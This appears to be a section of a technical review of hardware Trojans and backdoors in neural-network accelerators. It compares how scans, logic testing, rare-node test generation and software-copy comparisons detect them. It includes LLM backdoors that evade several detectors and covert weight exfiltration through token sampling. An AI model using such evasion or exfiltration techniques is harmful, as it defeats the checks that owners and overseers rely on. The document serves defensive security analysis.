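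HAMLOCK alters the network, so a scan of the network could detect it. Amgain and colleagues first tried two scans that check a network as a whole. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the network switch to one particular answer, and MNTD looks for statistical signs of tampering. Neither flagged a HAMLOCK network in any trial, but both also missed every network with DFBA, an ordinary software backdoor that the researchers used for comparison. The result therefore reflects the weakness of these two scans at least as much as HAMLOCK's ability to evade detection.

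Two other scans, TED and IBD-PSC, provide better evidence. They give each input a suspicion score. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two scans had AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 on DFBA, but only 0.47 to 0.51 on HAMLOCK.

These scans ran on the network without the Trojan hardware, so there were no Trojan-induced errors for them to detect. Their failure shows that a clean scan of the weights is weak evidence that the finished device is free of Trojans.

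Amgain and colleagues then ran two scans, STRIP and BBCaL, on the complete system, where the wrong answers do appear. Both scans need only inputs and outputs. They did no better, with AUCs between 0.37 and 0.60, but they also scored only 0.40 to 0.63 on DFBA. Both seem to be poor at finding this sort of backdoor wherever it is, so the experiment doesn't show that moving part of the attack into hardware helped hide it from them.

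The results for language models are more mixed. A scan called WeightWatch detected BadEdit, a software-only backdoor, almost perfectly, but its AUC on the split attack was between 0.48 and 0.54. Another scan, designed to reconstruct the hidden input pattern from the model, never recovered it. Like the image scans, both scans examined the model without the malicious hardware.

Scans of the complete system sometimes detected the attacks. ConfGuard, which monitors the model's output for signs of an attack, flagged only 2.1% of malicious inputs in one setting. Its scores there still helped distinguish malicious inputs from benign ones (AUC 0.82), so a different alarm threshold might have caught many more. BEAT, a scan designed for attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, caught 93% to 97% of malicious prompts in one version of the attack, with a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 5%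 to 12% in another version.

The evidence suggests that the attack evaded most of the scans without special adjustments, but evaded BEAT only with one. Amgain and colleagues say that BEAT works well against the unadjusted version, and that the version that escaped exploits a known limit of BEAT. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the attack evades these defenses "without any adaptive optimization".

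Retraining the network did not remove either attack. After several kinds of fine-tuning and pruning, HAMLOCK still succeeded on at least 89.5% of marked images. The language-model attack succeeded on 84% to 96% of prompts after a defense called CROW, which fine-tunes a model to make its layers behave more consistently.

### Circuit size and power

Many claims of stealth depend on the Trojan's size, since a larger circuit is usually easier to find. Published size percentages are hard to compare because each has a different baseline. For FPGAs, researchers measure size by counting lookup tables (small configurable blocks that perform the logic) and flip-flops (which each store one bit).

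| Study | Extra circuitry | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.088% of area | The memory controller alone |
| Warnecke and colleagues | 0.24% of circuit size | A commercial accelerator core |
| Amgain and colleagues, image classifiers | At most 0.10% of area | Three accelerator designs |
| Amgain and colleagues, language models | 4 lookup tables and 6 flip-flops | An accelerator for a very small language model |
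| *FINN-Tro* | Up to 6.71% more lookup tables and 7.49% more flip-flops | Two small FPGA accelerators |
| Heidary and Joardar | Virtually none | Simulated multipliers |

The percentage of power that HAMLOCK's Trojan adds depends heavily on how much the accelerator already uses. The more elaborate version draws 0.0237 milliwatts in every design, which is about 0.01% of the largest accelerator's 186.7 milliwatts but 3.39% of the most compact design's 0.70 milliwatts. The simpler version adds 1.14% to the most compact design.

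The HAMLOCK abstract gives only the low end of this range, with overheads "as low as 0.01%", and calls the hardware Trojan undetectable. Amgain and colleagues attribute the higher figure, 3.39%, to the small size of the host accelerator and consider it well below what side-channel tests can usually detect. That may be true given process variation, but they did not test it, and the answer depends on the chips, the instruments and the test. Their threat model concerns small, efficient accelerators, so the higher figure may be the most relevant one.

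The language-model figures have a similar problem. The Trojan raised estimated power from 10.294 to 10.301 watts, or 0.07%, but most of that total is static power, which the FPGA draws even when it isn't computing. The increase is 0.9% of dynamic power alone. The four lookup tables and six flip-flops are also a net difference between two builds, not a count of the Trojan's parts. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that the design tool gives slightly different results from run to run.

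That study also measured the attack's success rates on models with billions of parameters, but its hardware figures come from an accelerator for a model with 260,000. The Trojan would probably take up an even smaller share of a bigger accelerator, but the study doesn't establish both the attack's success and its hardware overhead for any single device.

The power figures in *FINN-Tro* are too noisy to support a conclusion. All six Trojan versions of the digit classifier were reported to use 2 to 9 milliwatts less than the clean version. Extra logic is unlikely to save power, so the differences probably come from how the tools arranged each design. For the object classifier, the figures ranged from 11 milliwatts below the clean version to 3 above it, although the text says all were within 9. *FINN-Tro* concludes that conventional power profiling would have difficulty identifying the Trojans.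 Its data show only that a single power total for each design does not distinguish the Trojan versions from the clean ones. Comparing detailed power measurements from many chips would be a much stronger test.

### Which hardware tests did the Trojans face?

Amgain and colleagues state that they did not run hardware tests on HAMLOCK. They judged both logic testing and side-channel analysis impractical. They thought a logic tester could not try enough inputs to reach the rare internal state that activates the Trojan. Side-channel analysis often needs special sensors on the chip, and they expected normal manufacturing differences to hide such a small circuit. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't justify the word "undetectable".

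Warnecke and colleagues also argue that detection would be difficult, though they did not attempt it. They assume the attacker is the designer or a supplier, so there is no golden reference for comparison. They conclude that the only option is to reverse-engineer the circuit and look for malicious functions in an unfamiliar design, which they consider impractical even though some governments have the resources to do it.

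However, they suggest that comparing many outputs with a software copy of the quantized network could reveal the misbehavior, though perhaps not the circuit responsible. If the tester can see only the final answers, the comparison would probably need images that contain the input pattern. If the tester can also read the logits, ordinary images might be enough, because the replaced parameters are used in every inference on the targeted network and should slightly change some of the logits.

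Of the recent papers, only the language-model study reports a test aimed at activating the hardware Trojan. Amgain and colleagues simulated the circuit with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, and the payload never activated. With no activations in *n* independent random trials, the 95% upper limit on the activation rate is about 3/*n*, or 3 in 100,000 for 100,000 trials. The test shows that random inputs rarely activate the Trojan, but a capable tester would not rely on them.

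In that study's abstract, the researchers also say that the attack evades inspection of the RTL code. They support this mainly with argument in their hardware evaluation. They explain why the Trojan should escape both GNN4TJ, a detector that uses machine learning to recognize suspicious structures in RTL, and methods that search for rarely active signals, but they give no detection scores for either. They deliberately left out tests on a physical device, which they describe as a separate research problem.

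The *FINN-Tro* Trojan passed the compiler's own verification, which was not designed to find Trojans. The check runs a single input and resets the circuit each time, so a trigger that counts inferences cannot reach its target count. But the trigger in the experiments fired early enough for the damage to appear in an ordinary accuracy test, which is how the researchers measured it. A customer who ran the same test on the finished board would have seen accuracy fall to 10% in the worst case. The paper proposes verification checkers as future work and reports no results from a dedicated Trojan detector.

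Heidary and Joardar argue that their wear-out attack is hard to detect because a new chip computes correctly and errors appear only after years of use, but they did not test this. They concede that changing more of the circuit makes the attack more likely to be noticed during visual inspection or testing after manufacture. In their simulations, which assumed idealized conditions, the tampered multipliers were already 16% to 29% slower than normally aged ones after one year. A test that tracked signal delay might therefore find the problem while the accelerator was still giving correct answers.

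## How does corrupting a network's arithmetic differ from leaking a key?

A Trojan that leaks a key can leave every specified output correct, so a tester who checks only outputs may miss it. A Trojan that corrupts a network's arithmetic must change some output to do harm, but the change may look like one of the network's ordinary mistakes, so a tester who measures only accuracy may miss it too.

| | Key-leaking Trojan in a cipher chip | Corrupting Trojan in an accelerator |
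|---|---|---|
| Do normal outputs change? | They need not | Some must |
| Is there an exact correct answer to check against? | Yes, for every key and input | Only if the buyer can reproduce the accelerator's arithmetic exactly |
| How far does an error spread? | Usually through the whole output block | Often no further than a slightly wrong logit |
| How much information must get out? | Typically 128 or 256 bits | None |

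The two columns differ in both the chip and the payload. The payload determines whether outputs change and how much information must get out, while the chip determines whether an exact answer exists and how far an error spreads. An accelerator that leaks secrets is therefore a mixed case, because all its answers can be right but the buyer has no published standard for checking them.

### Leaks that leave the outputs correct

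Researchers have demonstrated key-leaking Trojans in fabricated chips. *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* describes a chip that encrypts data with AES and transmits it by radio. The Trojan leaks the key through slight changes in the transmission, which stay within the specification's margins for process variation. The chip passes production tests of its digital and analog parts, but an eavesdropper who knows what to look for can recover the key. A follow-up, *Silicon Demonstration of Hardware Trojan Design and Detection in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, reports measurements of two such Trojans on 40 chips. Most accelerator studies offer weaker physical evidence than this. A Trojan that production tests miss may still be detectable by other methods.

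A specification can fix every bit of the encrypted message but can only set a permitted range for radio power, and this leak stays within that range. Similarly, if the buyer of an accelerator requires only a certain level of accuracy, a Trojan can corrupt some results and still meet that requirement.

### A small error in a sum

Suppose a neuron in the last layer has weights 3, −2 and 5, and receives activations 4, 1 and 2. Its logit should be

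3 × 4 + (−2) × 1 + 5 × 2 = 20

If a Trojan makes the accelerator read the last weight as 4, the logit falls from 20 to 18. The highest rival logit is 15, so the label doesn't change and an accuracy test doesn't detect the error. An exact comparison with the correct logit detects it.

The damage depends on the input as well as the weight. Here the weight is off by 1 and the activation is 2, so the sum is off by 2. If the Trojan made the accelerator read the weight as 2, the logit would fall to 14 and the rival would have the higher logit. If the activation were 0, the sum would be correct despite the wrong weight. Zeros are common inside a network because many layers replace negative results with zero.

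Errors in earlier layers can also disappear through rounding. An accelerator with 8-bit activations has to scale down each large sum before passing it to the next layer. If it divides by 16 and rounds to the nearest integer, 20 and 18 both become 1, so an error that changes a sum from 20 to 18 doesn't affect later layers.

When a Trojan changes the output label, an exact software copy of the network can help distinguish that error from the network's ordinary mistakes. Those come from the weights, so the copy makes the same ones on the same inputs. A mistake that only the accelerator makes points to a fault in the accelerator or an inaccurate copy.

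### The avalanche effect

Ciphers are designed to amplify small errors, a property called the avalanche effect. AES with a 128-bit key puts each 16-byte block through ten rounds of substitution and mixing, and a change to one byte reaches all 16 after two rounds. Flipping one input bit changes about 64 of the 128 output bits on average, and flipping a key bit has a similar effect on every block encrypted with that key.

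An error in a block cipher's input always changes the output, because two different input blocks never produce the same output block under a given key. If they did, the recipient couldn't tell which one to recover. A classifier, by contrast, reduces thousands of pixel values to one of perhaps ten labels, so an enormous number of different inputs must produce the same label.

The timing of the error matters in a cipher too. A fault in the last round of AES may alter only one byte of the encrypted block, but the recipient will still decrypt the block to nonsense.

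Networks tolerate many random errors, but a few well-chosen ones can ruin them. Lee and colleagues describe research in which 10 to 20 chosen bit flips reduced a quantized network's accuracy to that of guessing. *CacheTrap* (2025) reports that flipping one bit in a language model's cache can trigger behavior chosen by the attacker. The cache stores intermediate results for the text the model has processed so far. Neither attack involves a hardware Trojan.

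Even random errors can reduce a network's accuracy. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) reports how networks perform with random bit errors in their weights. MobileNetV3-Large, an image classifier with 32-bit floating-point weights, began to lose accuracy at an error rate below one in ten million. The network takes up about 175 million bits, so fewer than 18 flipped bits were enough. An 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, withstood an error rate of about one in a thousand, or nearly 500 flipped bits out of 492,000.

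The 8-bit version of LeNet-5 tolerated more errors than the 32-bit version, which Barbaza and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of floating-point exponents. An accuracy test is therefore likely to miss more small faults in an integer accelerator than in a floating-point one.

### Accelerators that leak

An accelerator's main secrets are its weights and its users' inputs. For language models, *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) also lists the quantization data and the cache, which holds information from users' prompts. Lee and colleagues note that these secrets are far larger than a cipher key, and that many attackers settle for something smaller, such as the network's architecture or the class of an input.

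*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early Trojan for stealing weights from an unusual kind of accelerator, which does its arithmetic with analog currents. Each weight is the conductance of a memory cell, and each activation is a voltage. The current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. This computes a weighted sum without digital multipliers, but it also makes the chip's power draw depend on the weights.

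Normally, many weights affect the power draw at once. The Trojan disables parts of the network so that an attacker with the device and an oscilloscope can attribute a power reading to a single weight. In simulations, Wu and colleagues recovered over 90% of the weights on each of four types of memory. The small network had about 41,000 weights and recognized handwritten digits with roughly 93% accuracy.

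The 90% figure doesn't hold for every simulated design. The share of weights recovered depended on how finely the chip converted currents into digital values. With one type of memory it was 64.1%, and two more bits of converter resolution raised it to 97.1%. But a thief may not need every weight. With 5-bit converters, the copied network's accuracy was within 2.65 percentage points of the original's on all four memory types.

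Unlike the radio Trojans, this one disturbs the chip's normal outputs while it is leaking, because the silenced neurons contribute nothing to the answer. Wu and colleagues estimate that a single Trojan trigger would fire by accident about once in 1,000 random test inputs. At that rate, a tester who applied 10,000 random inputs should expect about ten activations, although Wu and colleagues present the rate as evidence that the Trojan can evade detection. They found that simulated power traces were similar with and without the dormant Trojan, but they only argued that it would evade design-checking tools, because those tools were not open source. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) treats power leakage from such chips as a significant threat, but calls for tests on hardware under realistic conditions.

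Newer studies have moved to digital accelerators. Chandrasekar and Lam (2024), in *DNN model theft through trojan side-channel on edge FPGA accelerator*, used a Trojan to leak a network's architecture through a serial port. An architecture is mostly a list of layers and their sizes, so it contains much less data than the weights.

Barbaza and colleagues designed a Trojan that steals a neural network's weights from devices with both an accelerator and Wi-Fi. It hides the weights in the device's normal transmissions, where an attacker within radio range can collect them. An ordinary Wi-Fi receiver had the same error rate with and without the Trojan. The Trojan is always on, but it doesn't interfere with the arithmetic, so checking the network's answers wouldn't reveal it.

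The leak carried about 3,105 bytes per second on a busy connection. The table below gives the study's times for the three networks, along with times calculated at the same rate for secrets of other sizes.

| Secret | Size | Time to leak once |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit AES key | 16 bytes | 5 milliseconds |
| LeNet-5, 8-bit weights | 61,470 bytes | 20 seconds |
| Uncompressed color image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 bytes | 48 seconds |
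| LeNet-5, 32-bit weights | 246,824 bytes | 79 seconds |
| MobileNetV3-Large, 32-bit weights | 21.9 million bytes | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| Language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights | 70 billion bytes | 261 days |

Weak reception makes theft slower. At the lowest signal quality that the researchers considered adequate for fast Wi-Fi, the attacker needed up to nine copies of the weights to correct the errors by majority vote. For MobileNetV3-Large, those copies would take almost 18 hours to transmit. A thief can tolerate some errors in stolen weights if the copied network remains accurate, but a 128-bit cipher key with one wrong bit can't decrypt the data. A thief who knew that only one bit was wrong could still try all 128 corrections.

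The prototype demonstrated the radio leak but not theft from a working accelerator. The circuit board had no room for an accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They argue that the attack works on any accelerator because all accelerators keep their weights in on-chip memory. The weights of large networks don't all fit there at once, so the argument is most convincing for small networks.

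The Trojan added about 1% more logic, relative to the radio's digital circuitry alone. Barbaza and colleagues report no appreciable increase in power but give no figures. They write that this type of hidden channel bypasses all known defenses, but they also describe a neural network trained on radio signals that detects it. Information-flow tracking, which follows secret data through a design, could expose the path from the weights to the radio, but only for a buyer who has the RTL.

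User inputs can leak even without a Trojan. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) reconstructed color images from power readings taken by another circuit on the same FPGA. The victim circuit was only the first layer of a network, and machine learning filled in some of the detail, so the images show more than the power readings leaked. Still, a buyer who finds that an accelerator's power draw reveals something about its inputs can't conclude that someone has tampered with it.

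Some of an accelerator's secrets take fewer bits than a key. Ten bits can identify one of 1,000 classes, and one bit can report whether a medical scan looks cancerous. A Trojan that leaked only these outputs could use a much slower channel than one that leaked the weights, so it would probably be harder to find.

### Where the contrast fails

Cryptographic Trojans can corrupt results too. A textbook example halves the number of rounds in a cipher, which weakens the encryption. Anyone who compared the chip's output with published AES test values would notice immediately. But if the chips at both ends of a link had the same Trojan, messages would still decrypt correctly, so a test of the link alone would pass. Some cryptographic outputs have no exact correct value to check against. Many security chips generate random numbers to use as keys, and a tester can't predict the next one.

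Corruption and theft can also be steps in the same attack. Lee and colleagues describe research in which an attacker recovers a network's weights by deliberately causing errors and comparing the results with normal ones. In the attack Warnecke and colleagues built, the attacker has to extract the network before choosing which parameters to replace.

The contrast is weakest for language models, because their normal output can carry the leak. A language model usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from several plausible candidates. An attacker who controls these choices can encode data in them while the text still reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studied this kind of leak from compromised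 servers. Neither study involved a hardware Trojan, but someone checking the output would face the same problem if a Trojan had altered it.

A buyer can check the output by replaying the prompt on a trusted server with the same random seed, but even honest servers often produce different tokens. Floating-point rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can vary between systems, and the tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest responses, depending on the model, so treating every mismatch as an attack would raise too many false alarms to be useful. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because integers add up to the same total in any order unless the sum overflows. The accelerator's number format therefore partly determines whether a buyer has an exact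 answer to check against.

Statistical checks can still limit large leaks. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Small secrets are much harder to protect. In one test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, an attacker who knew the random seed leaked 0.0304 bits per token without setting off their alarm in 250 responses. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit key would take about 4,200, or roughly 3,000 words of English.

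## Does logic testing transfer?

Logic testing transfers only partly. Anyone who can run an accelerator can apply inputs and check the outputs without special equipment, but choosing inputs that will activate a Trojan is much harder. The best-known methods need the netlist, and they have worked best on circuits far smaller than an accelerator. For a buyer without a netlist, the most useful test is probably to compare the accelerator's outputs with those of an exact software copy of the network, but no one seems to have measured how many Trojans this catches.

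### Tests for manufacturing faults

Chip makers test their products for defects such as broken wires. They usually model a defect as a stuck-at fault, a wire that stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the circuit does. Automatic test-pattern generation (ATPG) software reads the netlist and, for each possible fault, searches for an input that would expose it. The input must set the wire to the opposite of its stuck value and make the difference show at an output the tester can see. For example, to check whether the output of a two-input AND gate is stuck at 0, the tester sets both inputs to 1 and sets the rest of the circuit so that the gate affects an output pin.

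Fault coverage is the share of modeled faults that a set of tests detects. A circuit with 10,000 wires has 20,000 possible stuck-at faults, so tests that detect 19,800 of them have 99% coverage. Registers complicate testing because they make the output depend on earlier inputs. Many chips therefore have a scan chain, a test mode that links the registers end to end so a tester can shift in any values and shift the results out.

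A chip can pass tests with 100% coverage and still contain a Trojan. If a foundry added the Trojan, its gates are not in the netlist, so the test-generation software created no tests for them. The tests could still activate the Trojan by accident, but a stuck-at test only has to expose a fault on one wire, while a trigger may need several wires to take rare values at once. Jain and colleagues add that foundries often run the production tests themselves, so an attacker there can see the test patterns and make sure none of them activates the Trojan.

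If a dishonest IP vendor inserts the Trojan, its gates are in the netlist, and ATPG software may well find an input that activates them. But the software also calculates the expected outputs from that netlist, so they include the Trojan's wrong answer and the chip passes. Replacing the expected outputs with trustworthy ones is difficult, because scan tests put the registers into states that may never occur in normal use. A software copy of the network can't predict what the circuit should do in those states.

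### The odds of finding a trigger at random

A tester without a netlist can try random inputs. If each test has probability *p* of meeting the trigger condition, and the tests are independent, the chance that *N* tests meet it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The chance that 32 random bits match one particular pattern is 2⁻³². A billion random tests would have about a 21% chance of hitting that pattern, and it would take about 13 billion to reach 95%. For a 64-bit pattern, the chance per test is 2⁻⁶⁴, and a billion tests would have only about a 5 in 100 billion chance of hitting it.

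*N* is the number of opportunities for the trigger to occur, which may be much larger than the number of images. A trigger that depends on a running sum has an opportunity at every multiply-accumulate. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs performs 262,144 of those per pass, so about 3,800 passes would provide a billion opportunities. A trigger that depends on the final answer has only one opportunity per image, so a device that processes 30 images per second would need about a year to reach a billion.

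The formula is only a rough guide, because the values in an accelerator are neither independent nor uniform. Consecutive frames from a camera are nearly identical, so a thousand of them may amount to only a few independent tests. The arithmetic also rules out many values. If a layer adds up 1,000 products of 8-bit integers, the total lies between about −16.3 million and 16.4 million, which is less than 1% of the values a 32-bit register can hold. Within that range, totals near the middle are usually much more common than those near the ends. The true probability of a given 32-bit value may therefore be thousands of times higher than 2⁻³², or it may be zero.

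Random images don't solve this and may produce fewer extreme values than ordinary photographs do. When every pixel is random, the bright and dark ones tend to balance out in a weighted sum, whereas a large area of bright sky in a photograph can push many terms in the same direction.

### Rare-node methods

A tester with a netlist can do better than guess. The best-known method is MERO, short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence", which Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO* (2009), designed to activate rare signals many times each. A node is a point in the circuit that carries one signal. The method has five steps:

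1. Simulate a Trojan-free netlist with many random inputs (100,000 in the study), and list the nodes that seldom take one of their two values.
2. Rank the random inputs by how many of these rare values each one produces.
3. Starting with the best input, flip one bit at a time and keep each change that produces more rare values.
4. Add the improved input to the test set if it helps a node that still needs more activations.
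5. Stop when every rare node has taken its rare value a set number of times, such as 1,000.

The tester then applies the inputs to the real chip and compares its outputs with those of the simulated netlist.

MERO does not try to guess which nodes a trigger uses, because there are too many combinations. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated that a circuit with only 451 gates has about a billion possible four-node triggers. Instead, MERO relies on the likelihood that if each node takes its rare value often enough, several will sometimes do so together. For a trigger with *n* independent nodes, the expected number of activations is

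*S* = *cR* × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*ₙ

where *R* is the required number of activations per node, each *p* is the probability of a rare value, and *c* is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. With *R* = 1,000, *c* = 1 and every *p* equal to 0.1, a two-node trigger should fire about 100 times, a four-node trigger once, and a seven-node trigger only once in 1,000 repetitions of the whole procedure.

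Chakraborty and colleagues simulated the method on eight benchmark circuits with about 1,000 to 6,500 nodes. The table gives the average share of sampled Trojans that each test set activated, and the share it detected.

| Test set | Two-node triggers: activated | Two-node triggers: detected | Four-node triggers: activated | Four-node triggers: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at ATPG tests | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
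| 100,000 random tests | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO (about 14,500 tests on average) | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

Stuck-at tests did badly on four-node triggers. MERO detected more Trojans than random testing did, with about 85% fewer tests. Detection figures are lower than activation figures because an active Trojan's error doesn't always reach an output. This gap could be wider in an accelerator, where rounding erases many small errors.

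The good results for random testing suggest that many of the sampled Trojans were fairly easy to activate. The study counted a node's value as rare if it occurred at most 20% of the time. Four independent nodes at that limit would all take their rare values together about once in 625 random tests. Triggers as rare as those in the accelerator studies would be much harder to find.

MERO also did worse than random testing on a 16-bit multiplier, the circuit that most resembles an accelerator's arithmetic. It detected 89.9% of the four-node Trojans, compared with 97.8% for random tests, although it used only 5,014 tests. Just 8% of the multiplier's nodes were rare, the lowest share of any circuit in the study, so random inputs seem to exercise a multiplier quite thoroughly.

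Triggers with memory are harder to activate. On three larger circuits, Chakraborty and colleagues tested Trojans with counters that had to pass through up to 32 states before the Trojan fired. MERO's detection rate fell from 93.6% with no counter to 87.7% with 32 states, while the rate for random tests fell from 92.6% to 78.2%. Jain and colleagues say that logic testing cannot detect sequential or analog Trojans. That claim is too strong for short counters but probably about right for a Trojan that waits through weeks of use. The MERO results also assume a full scan chain, which lets the tester set every register in the original design directly. A buyer of a finished chip may not have that access.

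### Larger circuits and newer methods

MERO does not scale well. According to *DETERRENT* (2022), its tests activated only 0.2% of the sampled triggers in a MIPS processor, a simple design by modern standards. A later method, TARMAC, finds groups of rare values that can all occur at once and generates a test for each group. *DETERRENT* reports that TARMAC outperformed MERO by a factor of 71 on average, but its results depend heavily on which groups it happens to sample.

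Several newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. TGRL learns which input bits to flip, and *DETERRENT* looks for a small set of tests that activates as many combinations of rare values as possible. *AdaTest* (2022), like MERO, first simulates random inputs to find rare nodes. It then estimates how hard each node is to control and observe, and generates new tests in rounds. *Multi-criteria Hardware Trojan Detection* (2023) objects that TGRL's developers never tested it on Trojan benchmarks, and that *DETERRENT* considers only how often signals switch.

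Designers can also make the circuit easier to test. *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023) proposes reducing the number of rare signals in a design, which shortens test generation and raises the chance of activating a Trojan. This could help a company that designs its own accelerator and distrusts the foundry, but it offers little to a buyer whose vendor controls the design.

All these methods start from a netlist. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to do without the netlist of the chip under test. They ran ordinary benchmark programs on an open-source processor to find rare internal events, such as a particular kind of memory error. For each event, a large language model wrote a short program to trigger it. If the program failed to compile, ran too long or missed the event, the system gave the model feedback and asked it to try again.

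Hasan and colleagues then ran the programs on two other processors, which they treated as black boxes. The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events on one processor and 86 of 101 on the other. These figures count activations and don't show whether a tester would notice a wrong output. The researchers could confirm each activation only because they had simulations of both processors, which a real buyer would not have. They also excluded signals that never changed during the benchmark programs on the first processor, and those may be the hardest to activate.

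### What changes in an accelerator

COVERT works because different processors can share a published instruction set, so a program written for one can run on another. Accelerators have no common instruction set, and knowing one vendor's design may be little help in understanding another's. Even a buyer who has the netlist must repeat the rare-node analysis whenever the weights change. The buyer also can't rely on an untrusted vendor's netlist for the expected outputs, though a software copy of the network can provide them for tests that use normal inputs.

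In other ways, an accelerator is easier to test than a processor. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 input pairs, so a tester can try all of them in every processing element. On a programmable accelerator, the tester can load test weights as well as test images, which gives much more direct control over the arithmetic. An accelerator built for one fixed network may not let the tester load weights.

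Such a test would find a Trojan that corrupts the product of one particular pair of numbers. It could miss a trigger that depends on several elements or on a series of values. Including the 32-bit running sum raises the number of combinations to 2⁴⁸, and testing them all would take more than three days at a billion tests per second. Test weights would also not activate a Trojan like the one Warnecke and colleagues built, which responds only to its target network.

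### Test images and the edge of the distribution

Buyers usually test an accelerator with images like those they expect in use. This is a sensible way to estimate accuracy but a poor way to find Trojans, because most internal values stay within their usual ranges. Clements and Lao wrote in 2018 that normal test data was very unlikely to reveal their Trojan. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about accelerator Trojans in general. Functional tests are likely to find a Trojan that activates often and has an obvious effect, but not one that rarely activates.

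The test images can also help the attacker. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) describes an attack by a hardware supplier who receives the trained network and 100 validation images for checking the finished design. The supplier uses the images to learn which values inside the network are rare but still possible. The Trojan activates when such a value occurs and is meant to cause a misclassification. It increased the number of lookup tables by 0.9% in an accelerator for handwritten digits and by 2.1% in one for small photographs.

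The Trojan activated on 20 of 1,000 images. This 2% rate is high for a hidden circuit, although Odetola and colleagues consider it stealthy. A tester who tried 100 new images would have an 87% chance of activating the Trojan. An attacker who can't control the device's inputs has to accept some risk that testing will activate it, since a trigger that never occurs in test images may not occur in use either. Even if the Trojan activated, a tester who checked only overall accuracy might dismiss the extra errors as ordinary mistakes.

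As a defense, Odetola and colleagues suggest randomly scaling the pixel values in the validation images before giving the images to the supplier. The supplier can still check that the hardware and software agree, but sees internal values that differ from those in real use. A trigger based on these values might then fire too often or never. Odetola and colleagues did not test this defense, and Lee and colleagues describe it as needing few resources but "not fool-proof".

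This defense has clear limits. Multiplying a whole image by one number changes its brightness but leaves the objects in it recognizable. The products in the first layer all change by the same factor, so much of the original pattern of values survives. Scaling each pixel separately would hide more, but a supplier who knows that the network reads road signs can still find other pictures of road signs. The defense also does nothing about a trigger that doesn't rely on the validation images.

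Altered images may be more useful after delivery. The buyer could test the accelerator with very dark, bright or high-contrast images that the supplier has never seen. With a software copy of the network, the buyer could also search for images that push each internal value beyond its usual range. This search would adapt MERO's idea to a network, but it would have the same weakness against triggers that need many rare values together. These images don't need labels, because the buyer only checks whether the accelerator and the software agree.

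### Comparison with a software copy

The software comparison suggested by Warnecke and colleagues has to use the quantized network, not the original. Quantization alone reduced their traffic-sign classifier's accuracy by 2.94 percentage points, so the two networks must have given different answers on at least 29 of every 1,000 images. A buyer who compared a Trojan-free accelerator with the original network would see the same differences.

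The result also depends on which weights the software copy uses. In one version of the HAMLOCK attack, the buyer trains the network and the supplier then alters it. Amgain and colleagues assume that no one inspects the altered network, because the buyer trusts it. But comparing the chip's answers with those from the buyer's own weights might reveal the alteration, even on ordinary images. The supplier could try to blame quantization for the differences, so the buyer has good reason to do the quantization or insist on a reproducible method. A buyer who downloaded an already altered network has no clean weights to compare with, so the chip and the software copy should give the same answers until an image contains the input pattern.

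How much a comparison reveals depends on what the buyer can read.

| What the buyer compares | Errors it can reveal | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Errors large enough to change the answer | The final answer |
| Logits | Smaller errors that reach the last layer | The score for every possible answer |
| Intermediate values | Errors that later layers would erase | The results of individual layers |

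Testers who can see logits as well as labels could need far fewer random tests to find a discrepancy. Suppose a Trojan changes the label on one image in 1,000 but changes a logit on one in 10. By the formula for random tests, comparing labels on 1,000 independent images would have a 63% chance of finding a discrepancy, while comparing logits on 50 would have a 99.5% chance.

Intermediate values can also show where an error begins, because the first layer whose output differs from the software's is the first one affected. Whether a tester can read these values depends on the design. The commercial accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues attacked processes a network in stages and writes the results to shared memory, where a tester may be able to read them. The accelerators in *FINN-Tro* have separate circuits for each layer and pass data directly from one to the next, so the buyer may see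 only the final output.

Integer arithmetic makes the comparison much stricter. An exact copy should match every value, so even a one-unit difference is evidence of a fault. But floating-point totals depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

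A buyer of a floating-point accelerator must allow a tolerance, and a Trojan can hide small errors within it. The possible damage to a classifier is limited, because if no logit is off by more than 0.01, the label can change only when the top two logits are within 0.02 of each other. Language models are more vulnerable because they choose a long series of tokens, and one changed token can alter all the later ones.

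Even an exact comparison can't find a Trojan that stays inactive throughout the test. The FINN compiler's single-input check missed a counting trigger for this reason, so a buyer looking for time-based triggers needs to run long series of inputs without a reset. A Trojan that leaks secrets without changing any output would pass no matter how long the test ran.

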